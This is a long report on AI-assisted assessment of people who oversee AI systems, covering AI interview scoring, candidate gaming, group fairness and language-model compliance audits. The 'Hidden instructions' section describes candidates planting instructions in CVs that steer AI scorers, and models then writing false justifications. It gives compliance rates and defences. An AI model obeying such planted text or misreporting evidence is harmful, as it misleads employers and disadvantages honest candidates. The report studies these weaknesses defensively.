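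Another study included people who weren't expecting any assessment. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. These modest shifts could change who gets a job. If an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified only with the AI assessor. Some of that 27% probably reflects ordinary variation, because people rarely answer the same questionnaire identically twice.

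Unease about a plausible output can be a useful signal in oversight. A caseworker might feel that something is wrong with a reasonable-looking refusal before she can say what, and open the file because of that feeling. If she thinks the scorer rewards only logic, she may leave the feeling out of her answer and describe a tidy procedure instead. The transcript would omit part of what makes her good at the job.

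In an exploratory analysis, Goergen and colleagues also found that people expecting an AI assessor emphasized ethical and social considerations less. An overseer needs such considerations to object to a recommendation that is calculated correctly but treats an applicant unfairly. Participants in these studies weren't asked about errors in AI output, so applying the results to oversight interviews is an extrapolation.

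An office probably can't avoid the effect by not telling candidates about the AI. The researchers surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a company's recruitment games, and most suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, although the company hadn't mentioned one. Promising that a human will make the final decision only partly reduces the effect. In a study that compared three kinds of assessment, the median total was 18 with an AI assessor, 19 with an AI followed by a human decision, and 20 with a human alone.

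Changing what people believe about the assessor worked better. The difference in how participants presented themselves to AI and human assessors disappeared when they first wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. When told that the algorithm might also focus on emotions and intuition, participants presented themselves as less analytical than they did for a human. Candidates seem to adapt to what they believe about the scorer, so the office should tell them truthfully what earns marks. If "something felt off, so I checked the file" is a good answer, the caseworker should know that before she starts.

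### Rehearsed phrases

Rehearsal can be honest preparation. A caseworker who learns the escalation procedure for her interview will still know it when she returns to her desk, but another candidate might learn the phrases without learning the procedure.

*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of AI job interviews and interviewed 17 people who had taken one. Nine of the 17 described deliberately using certain keywords, and five exaggerating their energy or expressions. One planned "keywords on cue" because the interviewer was "a system that can't ask follow-ups". The Reddit forums specialised in interview tips, so they can't show how common these tactics are. Many of the systems also had candidates answer a fixed list of questions in front of a camera, which makes rehearsal easier than it would be with a model that asks follow-up questions.

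Walsh and Ivan summarise the longer history of automated essay scorers rewarding the wrong things. Writers could raise their scores on early systems by repeating sentences or whole paragraphs. Phrases such as "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis" had an outsized effect on scores, and off-topic text could also distort them. More advanced language technology didn't always solve the problem. In a test by Ravindran and Choi, adding a second copy of an essay raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale. Walsh and Ivan's newer system penalised such copies, but adding a stock sentence still raised the score slightly.

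Essay length and linking phrases probably correlate with quality, but they become misleading once writers have a reason to use them just to raise their scores. Similarly, mentioning escalation might distinguish good overseers from bad ones in the first month of an AI assessment but be useless by the sixth, when everyone has heard that it scores well.

Gaming could make the assessment much less useful. In the earlier example of an office with 100 caseworkers, 15 of the 78 people rated "ready" (19%) weren't. Suppose a list of good phrases circulates and helps 12 more people pass, four who are ready and eight who aren't. The office would then rate 90 people "ready", and 23 of them (26%) wouldn't be, close to the 30% if it passed everyone.

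### Answers from another model

A candidate who hasn't rehearsed can get help during the interview. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, describes tools that show AI-generated answers on the candidate's screen but are hidden from an interviewer watching the shared screen. It also cites a 2026 report by the vendor Fabric in which 59% of hiring managers suspected candidates of using AI during live assessments. In a survey by Britain's Institute of Student Employers, 92% of employers suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, including unauthorised AI use, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026).

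These figures don't measure how many candidates cheat. The 92% includes employers that either suspected or proved misconduct, whether or not it involved AI, and a large employer could be counted after one doubtful applicant. Suspicion is also unreliable in individual cases. The signs Tech Times UK lists include delays, filler phrases and unnatural language, but an honest caseworker thinking hard in her second language might show all of these.

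Still, AI help makes a good answer harder to interpret. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) argues that a correct answer in a remote interview may no longer show who did the reasoning, but rejects the stronger conclusion that such interviews reveal nothing. *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) reports a survey of employers' practices in which 75% of respondents had trouble assessing candidates now that generative AI is available. One respondent described people who used it to prepare very well for the interview but turned out to have weaker skills once hired.

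People may also be more likely to use AI when they know an AI will judge their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. They told participants, at random, that either ChatGPT or a person would judge the captions. Those told to expect ChatGPT were about twice as likely to use outside tools, an increase of 9.7 percentage points. The researchers inferred tool use mainly from whether participants pasted in text.

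The same participants wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds, against 94). For a given length, quality was 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower, whether people or GPT-4o did the grading. The use of outside tools doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with help tended to be better. Participants may have taken less care when writing for a machine. Captioning pictures for a small bonus is very different from taking an assessment that affects someone's job, where candidates have more to gain from cheating and more to lose if caught.

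The scorer might then reward the AI-written text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs written by people before generative AI became widespread, had several models write their own versions, and used the same models as judges. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Preferences between different models' versions were less consistent.

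Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Candidates whose CVs were written by the model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written CVs. An employer that would shortlist ten of 100 candidates with human-written CVs would shortlist 12 to 16 of 100 with CVs written by the model. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

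Those models are from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may behave differently. A CV is also closer to a typed answer than to a spoken one. A caseworker who reads a model's answer aloud will probably change some of the wording, which might reduce the effect of any scorer bias toward that model's style. But in a written oversight assessment, an honest answer in plain words could score lower than a generated one with the same content.

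### Hidden instructions

A candidate can also try to control the scoring by hiding an instruction to the model in a CV or written answer. This can work because the model receives both its instructions and the candidate's words as text, and may follow instructions in either.

Roy and colleagues tested this with the CVs and four models from their study of scoring formats. Compliance with the hidden instructions fell from about 96% to under 6% once the system clearly separated the submitted text from its own instructions. The protection varied by model, and one model kept complying under one form of separation. Roy and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, so the results don't show what would happen if candidates kept trying new ones.

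A manager who reads only the model's explanation may find it convincing and miss the manipulation. In all 93 comparisons where an unauthorised instruction reversed the decision, new problems also appeared in the justification. For example, the model might report that a candidate met a requirement when the CV showed otherwise.

Hidden instructions are less of a threat in a spoken interview, because anyone who reads the transcript can see them. The risk is greater when the office collects written answers or work samples as well, and it also applies to documents an organisation gives an AI auditor.

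### Follow-ups, fresh cases and supervision

The evidence conflicts on whether an AI assessor can recognise when someone is putting on a performance. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports on a study in which AI could not tell when candidates exaggerated. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) found that AI analysing facial expressions and head movements detected impression management better than human interviewers did. The latter study relied on candidates' own reports of their impression management, a standard it acknowledges is debatable. Even a perfect detector would show only that the caseworker was selling herself, and she might still be an excellent overseer.

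An interviewer learns more by giving a candidate a task she can't have rehearsed than by asking her to describe how she works. Suppose the interviewer asks, "How do you oversee the system?" and she recites a memorised answer, "I verify outputs against the source documents and escalate concerns promptly." A scorer would have little reason to mark it down. The interviewer then shows her a recommendation to refuse an applicant for earning €520 a week, when the limit is €400. The file contains a payslip for €520 covering 1 to 14 March. On this evidence she should not approve the refusal, because the payslip covers two weeks and the applicant earns €260 a week.

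The candidate can't answer this with her memorised sentence. She has to notice that the payslip covers two weeks, which makes the applicant's income €260 a week and puts it under the limit. If she says she would verify the figure, the interviewer can ask her to do it now. A strong candidate might also ask whether the system has misread other fortnightly payslips.

If every case contains a mistake, candidates will learn to object to everything, so the interviewer should mix in sound recommendations. A candidate who guesses at random whether to approve each of five cases has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. The interviewer could also ask candidates how uneasy they feel about each case before asking for reasons. If their unease is consistently higher for the flawed cases, it is a useful signal even when they can't explain it.

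The table compares how well three defences should work against each behaviour. None of the studies tested these defences on people who oversee AI, so the entries are inferences.

| Behaviour | Follow-up questions | Fresh cases | Supervised session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding more analytical | Help if they invite doubts and hunches | Help if marks depend on finding the error | Little effect |
| Rehearsed phrases | Help if they ask for specifics | Strong defence | Little effect, since she can memorise beforehand |
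| Answers from another model | Some help, but the model can answer these too | Weak defence if the model can see the case | Strong defence if she has no access to outside tools |
| Hidden instructions | No protection | No protection | Some help, but not against documents prepared earlier |

Follow-ups have some support from people who hire. Respondents in *Four Years of GenAI* said that asking candidates to explain their work is "hard to fake, even with AI assistance". This is an opinion rather than a test result, and it may stop being true as live tools get faster. Follow-ups can also give away the answer, as they did in the Illinois exam. "What does the payslip show?" is a reasonable question, but "Does the payslip cover one week or two?" points the caseworker to the detail she should find herself.

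Cases stay new to candidates only if the assessor keeps varying them. An office shouldn't leave the choice of case to the model, which might keep picking the same one, as the voice agents at New York University did. A model can easily write new cases, but someone who knows the benefit rules has to check that the supposed error is really an error. If candidates can photograph a case or paste it into a chatbot, it tests the chatbot as much as the candidate, and a current model would easily solve the payslip case.

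Supervision is the most direct answer to that problem, and some employers have returned to it. One recruitment firm in Dallas estimated that requests for in-person interviews had risen from 5% to 30% among its clients in a year, according to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025). Supervision reduces the savings that made an AI assessor attractive, although one invigilator can watch a whole room. The office also learns only what the caseworker does while someone is watching.

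*Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* suggests instead letting candidates use AI when the job involves it, and assessing how well they verify and correct the result. This suits oversight unusually well. The office could give the caseworker a chatbot that is sometimes wrong about the files, then mark whether she checks what it tells her. If she repeats its false claim that the applicant earns €520 a week, she has made the kind of mistake the assessment is meant to find.

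## Whether AI assessment is fair across groups

Even if nobody games an assessment, it can treat some honest candidates worse than others. A caseworker might abandon the interview because the format puts her off, finish it but fail, or score lower than a colleague who is no better at catching errors. An office needs a different statistic to detect each problem.

### Three measures of fairness

The office can check who takes the assessment by comparing completion rates, the share of invited people in each group who finish. It can compare who passes by dividing the lower group pass rate by the higher one. A long-standing guideline in US employment law treats a ratio below four fifths (0.80) as a sign that a selection method may disadvantage a group. The office can also check whether equally competent people get equal scores by comparing the average scores of people from different groups who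 do equally well on a criterion, such as the share of seeded errors they catch.

Suppose an office assesses 100 caseworkers who grew up speaking its working language and 100 who learned it as adults. In the first group 50% pass, and in the second 35% pass, so the ratio of their pass rates is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, below the guideline. Two very different situations could produce this result, even if everyone who passes can do the job.

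| | First-language group | Second-language group |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation A:** can catch errors | 50 | 35 |
| Pass the assessment | 50 | 35 |
| Competent people who pass | 100% | 100% |
| **Situation B:** can catch errors | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the assessment | 50 | 35 |
| Competent people who pass | 100% | 70% |

In situation A the assessment is accurate, and the office should ask why fewer people in the second group can catch errors. Perhaps they got worse training. In situation B the assessment fails 15 people who can do the job. The pass rates are the same in both situations, so the office can't tell which one it is in without other evidence of who catches errors.

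A pass-rate ratio of 1.00 doesn't prove fairness either. If two groups receive the same number of invitations, 80 people in one and 60 in the other finish the interview, and half of those who finish in each group pass, the ratio among those who finished is 1.00. Among everyone invited, it is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

### Who finishes a recorded interview

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,296 applicants for programming, web design and content jobs in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned most applicants to answer five set questions alone in a recorded audio or video interview. The invitation said whether AI or the hiring team would assess the answers. Another 94 applicants got a live interview on Zoom, and 667 only had to click a link to confirm their interest.

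Men and women were equally likely to click the link, but men were 5.1 percentage points more likely than women to finish the recorded interview. There was no similar gap by race. The table shows how many applicants continued, by qualification.

| Applicants | Clicked the link | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| College degree or above | 87% | 67% | 41% |
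| Top 10% by experience | 89% | 78% | 36% |
| Top 10% by CV score | 92% | 71% | 44% |

Avery and colleagues emphasise that recorded interviews deter the most qualified applicants. They do, but not much more than they deter everyone else, and applicants with the best CVs finished slightly more often than average. An employer would lose about half of its best applicants without ending up with an obviously weaker pool. (The live figures for the top groups come from a handful of people each.)

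AI scoring doesn't seem to be the main deterrent. Completion was 3 points lower among applicants who were told that AI would assess them, but this could be chance, and the difference was about the same for women and men. In a separate survey of 606 people, respondents rated a recorded interview as less fair than a live one (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10) and thought the employer had invited more people to the recorded one. A conversation with an AI interviewer might put off more or fewer people than a recorded interview. An office can make the interview compulsory for its existing staff, but they may still feel it is unfair.

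### The same interviews scored by recruiters and by AI

A common reply to worries about AI scoring is that human interviewers are biased too. Avery and colleagues could compare AI and human scores directly because a commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews. The tool used only the transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings.

The AI scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored women 0.11 lower, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI also scored under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, 0.19 standard deviations higher than white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. As a result, the AI's shortlists included more women and under-represented minorities than the recruiters' did.

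| | Everyone interviewed | Recruiters' top 25% | AI's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The AI's shortlist was more diverse than the recruiters', but only the AI's fell below the four-fifths guideline. Based on these shares, men reached the AI's shortlist at about 0.65 times the rate of women, while women reached the recruiters' shortlist at about 0.84 times the rate of men. The AI's gap doesn't by itself show unfairness to men, because more women had dropped out by this stage and those who remained may have been unusually strong candidates. Controlling for applicants' backgrounds removed about half of the gap.

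Later outcomes give some support to the AI's scores. Avery and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants whose AI scores were one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. The difference was 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores, and it fell to 0.9 once the analysis included the AI's scores. The AI's scores predicted outcomes about equally well for men and women and across racial groups.

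However, the AI's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who had a new job or role. Equal prediction also doesn't rule out bias, because if the tool took half a point off every woman's score, the relationship between score and outcome among women would stay the same. And getting a job depends partly on interviewing well and on employers' prejudices, so it is weak evidence of who would notice a wrongful refusal.

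The recruiters had other weaknesses. Their scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later one, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, which suggests that first impressions influenced their later scores. Their scores also rose and became less predictive during the day. These problems add error but don't necessarily harm any particular group. A biased model could do more damage than a biased recruiter because it may score everyone, but it is easier to check. An office can run the same answer through a model twice with one detail changed, whereas a recruiter may remember the first version.

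### Names and background details

The easiest detail to change is a name, and several earlier audits found bias by changing it. Roy and colleagues cite a large experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which models gave higher scores to CVs with women's names and lower scores to CVs with names associated with Black men.

Their own audit, from November 2026, found little or no bias overall. They put 400 first names, associated with five racial or ethnic groups, on otherwise identical CVs. Three of the four models showed no significant differences between groups. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29. For example, its median score for one surgeon's CV was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

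Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and again found no overall difference. But GPT-OSS-120B scored one engineer's CV 55 with one surname and 78 with another, when the pass mark that suited that model was 73. Gaps like this went in both directions. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the gaps are probably among the most extreme. They may be noise rather than prejudice, but the candidate who gets 55 is rejected in either case.

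Other details about a person can also affect how a model assesses their work. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a study by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 tended to give the same student writing lower scores when told that the writer came from a poor background or an underperforming public school. A more recent Stanford study of feedback, rather than scores, found that four models gave essays more praise when told that the writer was Black, according to JBHE's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*. Mei Tan, who led the study, told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". Praise could also harm a caseworker if it replaces the criticism she needs to improve.

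An office can avoid much of this by not giving the scorer names or background information, though it can't hide how a person writes or speaks.

### Essay scores by ethnicity and first language

Researchers have studied the fairness of AI assessment across groups most closely in essay scoring. The testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 student essays. NextShark's *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* reports that the model scored Asian American students 1.1 points lower than human raters did, compared with 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students.

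This could be bias against Asian Americans, but it could also arise because they had the highest average scores from both humans and the model. The Hechinger Report notes that human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, while GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6. A model that almost never gives a 6 will take the most points from the best writers, whatever their ethnicity. Separating the two explanations would require comparing essays that human raters had scored equally.

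*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) compares a model's scores across first languages for essays that human raters had placed in the same band: low, medium or high. The model, a specially trained version of Gemma 3, scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. Within every band, speakers of four European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 5. Of the essays that humans had placed in the high band, the model did the same for 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

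If the high band were the pass mark, this would look like situation B. But the band covers scores from 4 to 5, and the German speakers' essays may have been better within it. That is plausible because 61% of their essays reached the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. Or the model may have penalised features of wording or organisation that the marking guide doesn't count. Gayed can't tell which explanation is right because the public data contain only the bands. An office would have the same problem if it recorded only whether caseworkers were "good" or "poor" at catching errors.

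Rewriting tests don't have this problem. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* tested non-native phrasing, such as "2x is becoming 8", as one of its styles. Although the models were instructed to ignore style, LLaMA took an average of 1.35 points out of 10 off essays with this phrasing, and Qwen took off 0.90. As with the other styles, the penalty was smaller in mathematics and programming. The researchers wrote the non-native versions themselves, and real second-language writing may be less exaggerated.

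In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took 394 real explanations by school students that contained features of African American English, such as "they is", and made copies with those features changed to standard English. The change made no difference to GPT-4o's scores. They also cite research on essay grading in which GPT-4 was slightly less biased against the dialect than human graders, which further supports the reply about human bias. Questions with specific right answers may therefore also be fairer to second-language caseworkers.

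A model may also infer a writer's background from the text alone. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess from students' essays whether they were native English speakers, and had it score the essays in a separate session. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic, but calling every writer a native speaker would have been right for 75% to 97% of the essays. On some topics, its scores for non-native writers were less accurate when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Recognising them didn't necessarily cause the errors, because essays with obvious second-language features may be harder to score. Race seems harder to detect. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated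 Texts*, found that models struggled to infer it from writing samples.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested automated scorers for French certification essays with three fairness measures and found no overall bias by language or gender. It did find a small language bias among essays on which the human raters agreed only weakly. If the same is true of interviews, an office should check for bias most carefully in the answers its own experts disagree about.

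### Accents, small samples and disability

Spoken interviews add another source of error, because software usually transcribes the speech before a model scores it. If the caseworker says "payslip" and the software writes "place slip", she could lose the points for naming the right check. Scoring only the transcript, as the tool in the hiring experiment did, keeps her accent from influencing the scorer directly but leaves transcription errors in place. The office could correct a sample of transcripts by hand, rescore them, and see whether the scores change more for some groups than for others.

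Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, warns that speech recognition is less accurate for beginners with strong accents, and that the problem may be worse for some first languages than others. Uehara scored the fluency of 130 English learners using measures such as how long they paused and how fast they spoke. These measures make sense in a language test, but a scorer that used them in an oversight interview would penalise people for pausing to think.

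Uehara also checked how well the scores correlated with human ratings within each language group. The correlations ranged from 0.40 for Taiwanese speakers to 0.94 for Thai speakers, but the groups had only 4 to 20 people each. The 95% confidence interval for the Taiwanese group runs from −0.16 to 0.85 and overlaps those of the other groups. The four groups with four people each gave no stable estimate. Uehara concludes that the data can't show whether the scorer is fair. Even with larger groups, these correlations would show only whether the scorer ranked people correctly within a group. They would not detect a scorer that ranked every Taiwanese speaker correctly but scored all of them a point too low.

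Most offices would have the same difficulty. If 10 of 20 first-language caseworkers and 7 of 20 second-language caseworkers pass, the ratio of pass rates is again 0.70, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 45 percentage points in favour of the first group to 15 in favour of the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 50% and 35%, an office would need about 170 people in each group. Small offices would have to pool their results or ask the vendor for data.

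Group comparisons are even harder for disability, because an office may have only one or two people with a particular condition. There is also little research. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2026 review of disability and AI-mediated hiring by Guler and Zhu, but of the 40 works *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* analyses, none tests usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

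Some risks are still easy to foresee. A voice agent that interrupts pauses, as the ones at New York University did, would disadvantage someone who stammers. Someone with dyslexia might do better speaking than typing, even though spelling errors barely affected the scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested. With so few people, the office can compare each person's scores under different conditions. If someone's score rises sharply when she can type her answers or take more time, the usual format probably understated what she knows.

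### Finding out whether a second-language overseer is under-scored

Suppose a nurse checks an AI system's warnings about patients and works in her second language. She often notices when a warning rests on a faulty reading, but in her assessment interview she says only "I look at patient, number is wrong" and gets two points out of five. To find out whether the score is unfair, the hospital needs to know each nurse's interview score, her first language, and how well she catches the system's mistakes.

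The hospital could give all its nurses the same set of warnings, including 20 planted errors and many correct warnings, and count the errors they catch and their false alarms. It could then compare the interview scores of nurses with similar results. If, among nurses who catch about 15 errors, those working in their first language average 3.8 in the interview and the others average 3.1, the interview seems to under-score the second group by 0.7 points. The evidence is stronger if the gap also appears among nurses who catch 10 or 18 errors.

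This comparison can go wrong if the count of errors is noisy and the groups differ in average ability. Suppose first-language nurses catch 80% of errors on average and second-language nurses 70%, and the count has a reliability of 0.5. The best estimate of a nurse's true rate is then

group average + 0.5 × (her result − group average)

For a nurse who caught 75% of the seeded errors, the estimate is 77.5% in the first group and 72.5% in the second. A fair interview would therefore give the first group higher scores, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that it was biased. With enough seeded errors to raise the reliability to 0.9, the estimates are 75.5% and 74.5%, and the false gap shrinks to one percentage point.

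The hospital can get more direct evidence by interviewing each second-language nurse in both languages, in random order, using different cases of equal difficulty. If a nurse scores four in her first language and two in her second, most of the difference probably comes from the language. This comparison is fair only if the scorer works equally well in both languages, so the hospital should also interview fully bilingual nurses in both.

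Some language skill may be part of the job. If a nurse has to phone a doctor to stop a treatment, she can't intervene correctly unless the doctor understands her. The hospital should then test that call and grade her on whether the doctor would know what to stop and why, not on her grammar.

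## How language models audit organisations

Testing caseworkers can't show whether their office lets them stop a wrongful refusal, so organisational readiness needs a separate assessment, usually an audit. The auditor examines the office's controls, which are the measures it uses to manage particular risks. Examples include a rule that a person must approve every refusal and a log of the refusals that people overrode.

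A language model can read policies and logs far faster than a human auditor, but there is little research on how well it judges them. The most detailed study here is a master's thesis on the security and governance of AI systems. Only one of its 30 controls deals mainly with human oversight, so the thesis is better evidence of how models audit in general than of how they would audit oversight.

### From a list of controls to a report

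*AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026) describes an audit tool built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tool first chooses controls from a library of 30, with five in each of six areas such as governance, data and monitoring. It uses a fixed table that lists which controls apply to each kind of system and in what order. Bhaladhare kept the language model out of this step so that two audits of the same kind of system would use the same controls.

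For each control, the person running the audit types an answer to the tool's question and attaches files, which can include policies, screenshots, spreadsheets and logs. Each question calls for a particular document. The question about who is responsible for a system, for example, calls for the name of the AI Model Owner or AI Risk Officer and the chart that sets out this person's authority. An organisation that can't produce the chart has a gap, even if its staff describe their roles confidently.

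The model then reads the answer and the files and grades the control from 0 to 5.

| Grade | What the organisation has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A claim with no document behind it |
| 2 | A partial or one-off effort |
| 3 | A formal policy, consistently applied, with documents to prove it |
| 4 | All of that, plus figures tracked over time and linked to reviews or repairs |
| 5 | All of that, plus automated monitoring and a record of improvement over several periods |

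Along with the grade, the model gives a short reason, one strength, one gap and one recommendation. The person running the audit accepts the grade or changes it. At the end, the tool adds up the grades, divides the total by the maximum possible and lists every control that scored 2 or less, worst first.

The list matters more than the total, because the total can look good even when an organisation scores 0 on human oversight. An organisation with that 0 and a 4 on each of the other 29 controls would score 116 out of 150, or 77%, which is higher than the best organisation in Bhaladhare's study.

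The choice of controls also limits what the audit can find. The human oversight control covers whether the software forces a person to approve high-stakes decisions and whether the organisation keeps and reviews a log of overrides. None of the 30 controls covers whether the overseers have enough time or are good at finding errors.

### Controls that exist and controls that work

Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A control is well designed if following it as written would prevent or catch the problem it is meant to address. It operates effectively if people follow it and it does prevent or catch that problem.

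Suppose the benefits office has a policy that a caseworker must review every refusal the system recommends, may override it, and must record her decision. The design is sound. According to the log for the last quarter, caseworkers reviewed 400 refusals and approved all of them.

The obvious suspicion is that they have stopped reading the files, but a flawless system would produce the same log. To tell the difference, the auditor needs an estimate of how often the system is wrong. If 2% of its refusals are wrong and caseworkers catch half of those, they should override about 1% of refusals. The chance of seeing no overrides in 400 reviews is then

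(1 − 0.02 × 0.5)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 2%. Either the system makes fewer mistakes than that, or the caseworkers are missing far more than half of them. An expert who rechecked a sample of the approved refusals could find out which. Timestamps would help too, since nobody can read an application in six seconds.

An auditor who read only the policy would learn none of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists examining documents, interviewing people and testing the control as the three ways to assess a control. Bhaladhare ties these methods to the grades: interviews support grades 0 and 1, documents support 2 and 3, and tests support 4 and 5. But the tool receives only typed answers and files. If an organisation uploads a report on a test it ran, the model examines the report and does not test the control, so even a grade of 5 is based on documents.

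Some documents are much better evidence than others. A policy is evidence of how a process is designed, while a complete log of decisions and times is at least some evidence that the process operates. Bhaladhare acknowledges that an organisation with many correct-looking but empty documents could score higher than it deserves, and recommends that people look more closely at such cases.

### Three invented organisations

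Bhaladhare tested the tool on three invented organisations and wrote their policies, logs and test reports. The weakest, a company with a public chatbot for human resources questions, had no evidence for seven controls. The middle one had an internal help-desk assistant and documents that were each complete except for one deliberate gap. The strongest was a bank with a financial advice tool, board-approved policies and an outside security test.

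Two assessors graded the same 90 controls (30 for each organisation) without seeing the model's grades. One was a graduate student who had done security audits in academic research, and the other was a professional with experience of compliance audits. The model's grade was within half a point of their average on 73 controls (81.1%). The assessors agreed with each other on 65 (72.2%).

The two figures measure different things, though Bhaladhare considers the first favourable in light of the second. The 72.2% counts only identical grades from the two assessors. If one gives a control 3 and the other gives it 4, they count as disagreeing, but the model is compared with their average of 3.5 and counts as agreeing if it gives either grade. A fair comparison would count how often the model gave the same grade as each assessor, which the thesis doesn't report.

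A more serious problem is that all the graders may have seen the expected grades. Before the tests, Bhaladhare wrote an overview of each organisation that included the expected range of grades for every control, and the assessors had these overviews while they worked. The thesis's inventory of evidence also lists the overviews as files submitted for all controls, so the model may have read them too. The graders did not always give the expected grades. On one of the help-desk company's risk controls, for example, the model and both assessors gave 4 where Bhaladhare had expected 3. Still, agreement between graders who have all seen the expected grades is weak evidence that any of them can judge documents.

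The thesis also contains two incompatible sets of results. Each organisation's overall percentage should equal its average grade divided by five, but none does.

| Organisation | Reported overall score | Reported average grade | Score that this average implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources chatbot | 23% | 0.80 | 16% |
| Help-desk assistant | 33% | 2.20 | 44% |
| Bank | 71% | 4.03 | 81% |

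The main text reports 29 grades of 4 and one of 5 for the bank, but the control-by-control log in the appendix has 24 grades of 4, four of 1, one of 3 and one of 5. The 81.1% agreement seems to be based on the main text's grades. Neither assessor graded the bank below 3, so with the four 1s the model would have graded too low more often than the nine times the thesis counts. Using the appendix's grades for the bank would reduce the agreement to 78% at worst, so this discrepancy probably matters less than the answer sheet. Both sets of grades also put the organisations in the intended order, which is modest evidence that the model can do the easier task of telling very good paperwork from very bad paperwork.

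### Claims without documents and documents that don't fit

The model and the assessors disagreed about the company with the human resources chatbot, which claimed to test its system against attacks and to protect personal data but supplied no documents. The model scored both controls 1, while both assessors scored them 3 because the descriptions were specific and plausible.

The model was right by the tool's own scale, which requires documents for a 3. But Bhaladhare treats its strictness as something to correct, and suggests showing the model examples in which detailed, believable claims earn a 3. This seems like a mistake for an audit of oversight, because an office can describe a careful review process whether or not anyone follows it, and a language model can help it write the description. A strict model will give a low grade to an office with good habits and poor records, but the auditor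 could deal with that by watching the caseworkers review some files.

Even the strict model gave some credit for description. A bare "yes" earned a 1, but a "yes" that named a document and explained how far the work had progressed could earn a 2 without any attached evidence.

The model sometimes scored a control higher than the assessors did when an organisation supplied the wrong document. For the help-desk company's privacy control, Bhaladhare deliberately attached a governance document of the wrong type. The model found some relevant passages in it and gave the control 3, while both assessors gave it 2. But when the person running the bank's audit attached a monitoring report instead of a list of the tools the AI system could use, the model gave that control 1.

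That upload was one of seven cases in which the right evidence existed but never reached the model, so the model's grades were too low. A real organisation might also leave files out on purpose. Leaving out a policy lowers the organisation's grade, but leaving out an incident report could raise it, because the auditor wouldn't know about the incident. Bhaladhare notes that organisations may have legal or commercial reasons not to send such reports to an outside AI provider. An auditor who relies on the organisation to choose the files will therefore tend to miss the most damaging ones.

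### The grade for human oversight

The model gave the help-desk company a 3 for human oversight, and both assessors gave it a 2. The inventory lists no document for this control apart from the overview. A 3 requires formal documentation. If the inventory is complete, this control had none, and the model was more lenient here than it was with undocumented claims elsewhere.

The model gave the bank only one 5, for human oversight. According to the appendix, the bank's software forced a person to approve important decisions, and the bank kept an audit log for seven years and had a rubber-stamping detector with a 95% threshold. The same entry records that the bank hadn't provided the raw override logs, which could have shown whether reviewers ever disagreed with the system. The model therefore gave its top grade without the best available evidence that the control operated.

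One of the assessors also gave this control a 5. The thesis doesn't report the grade from the other assessor, an industry professional, but its other figures imply a 3 or 4, because the professional gave the bank only two 5s, both for other controls.

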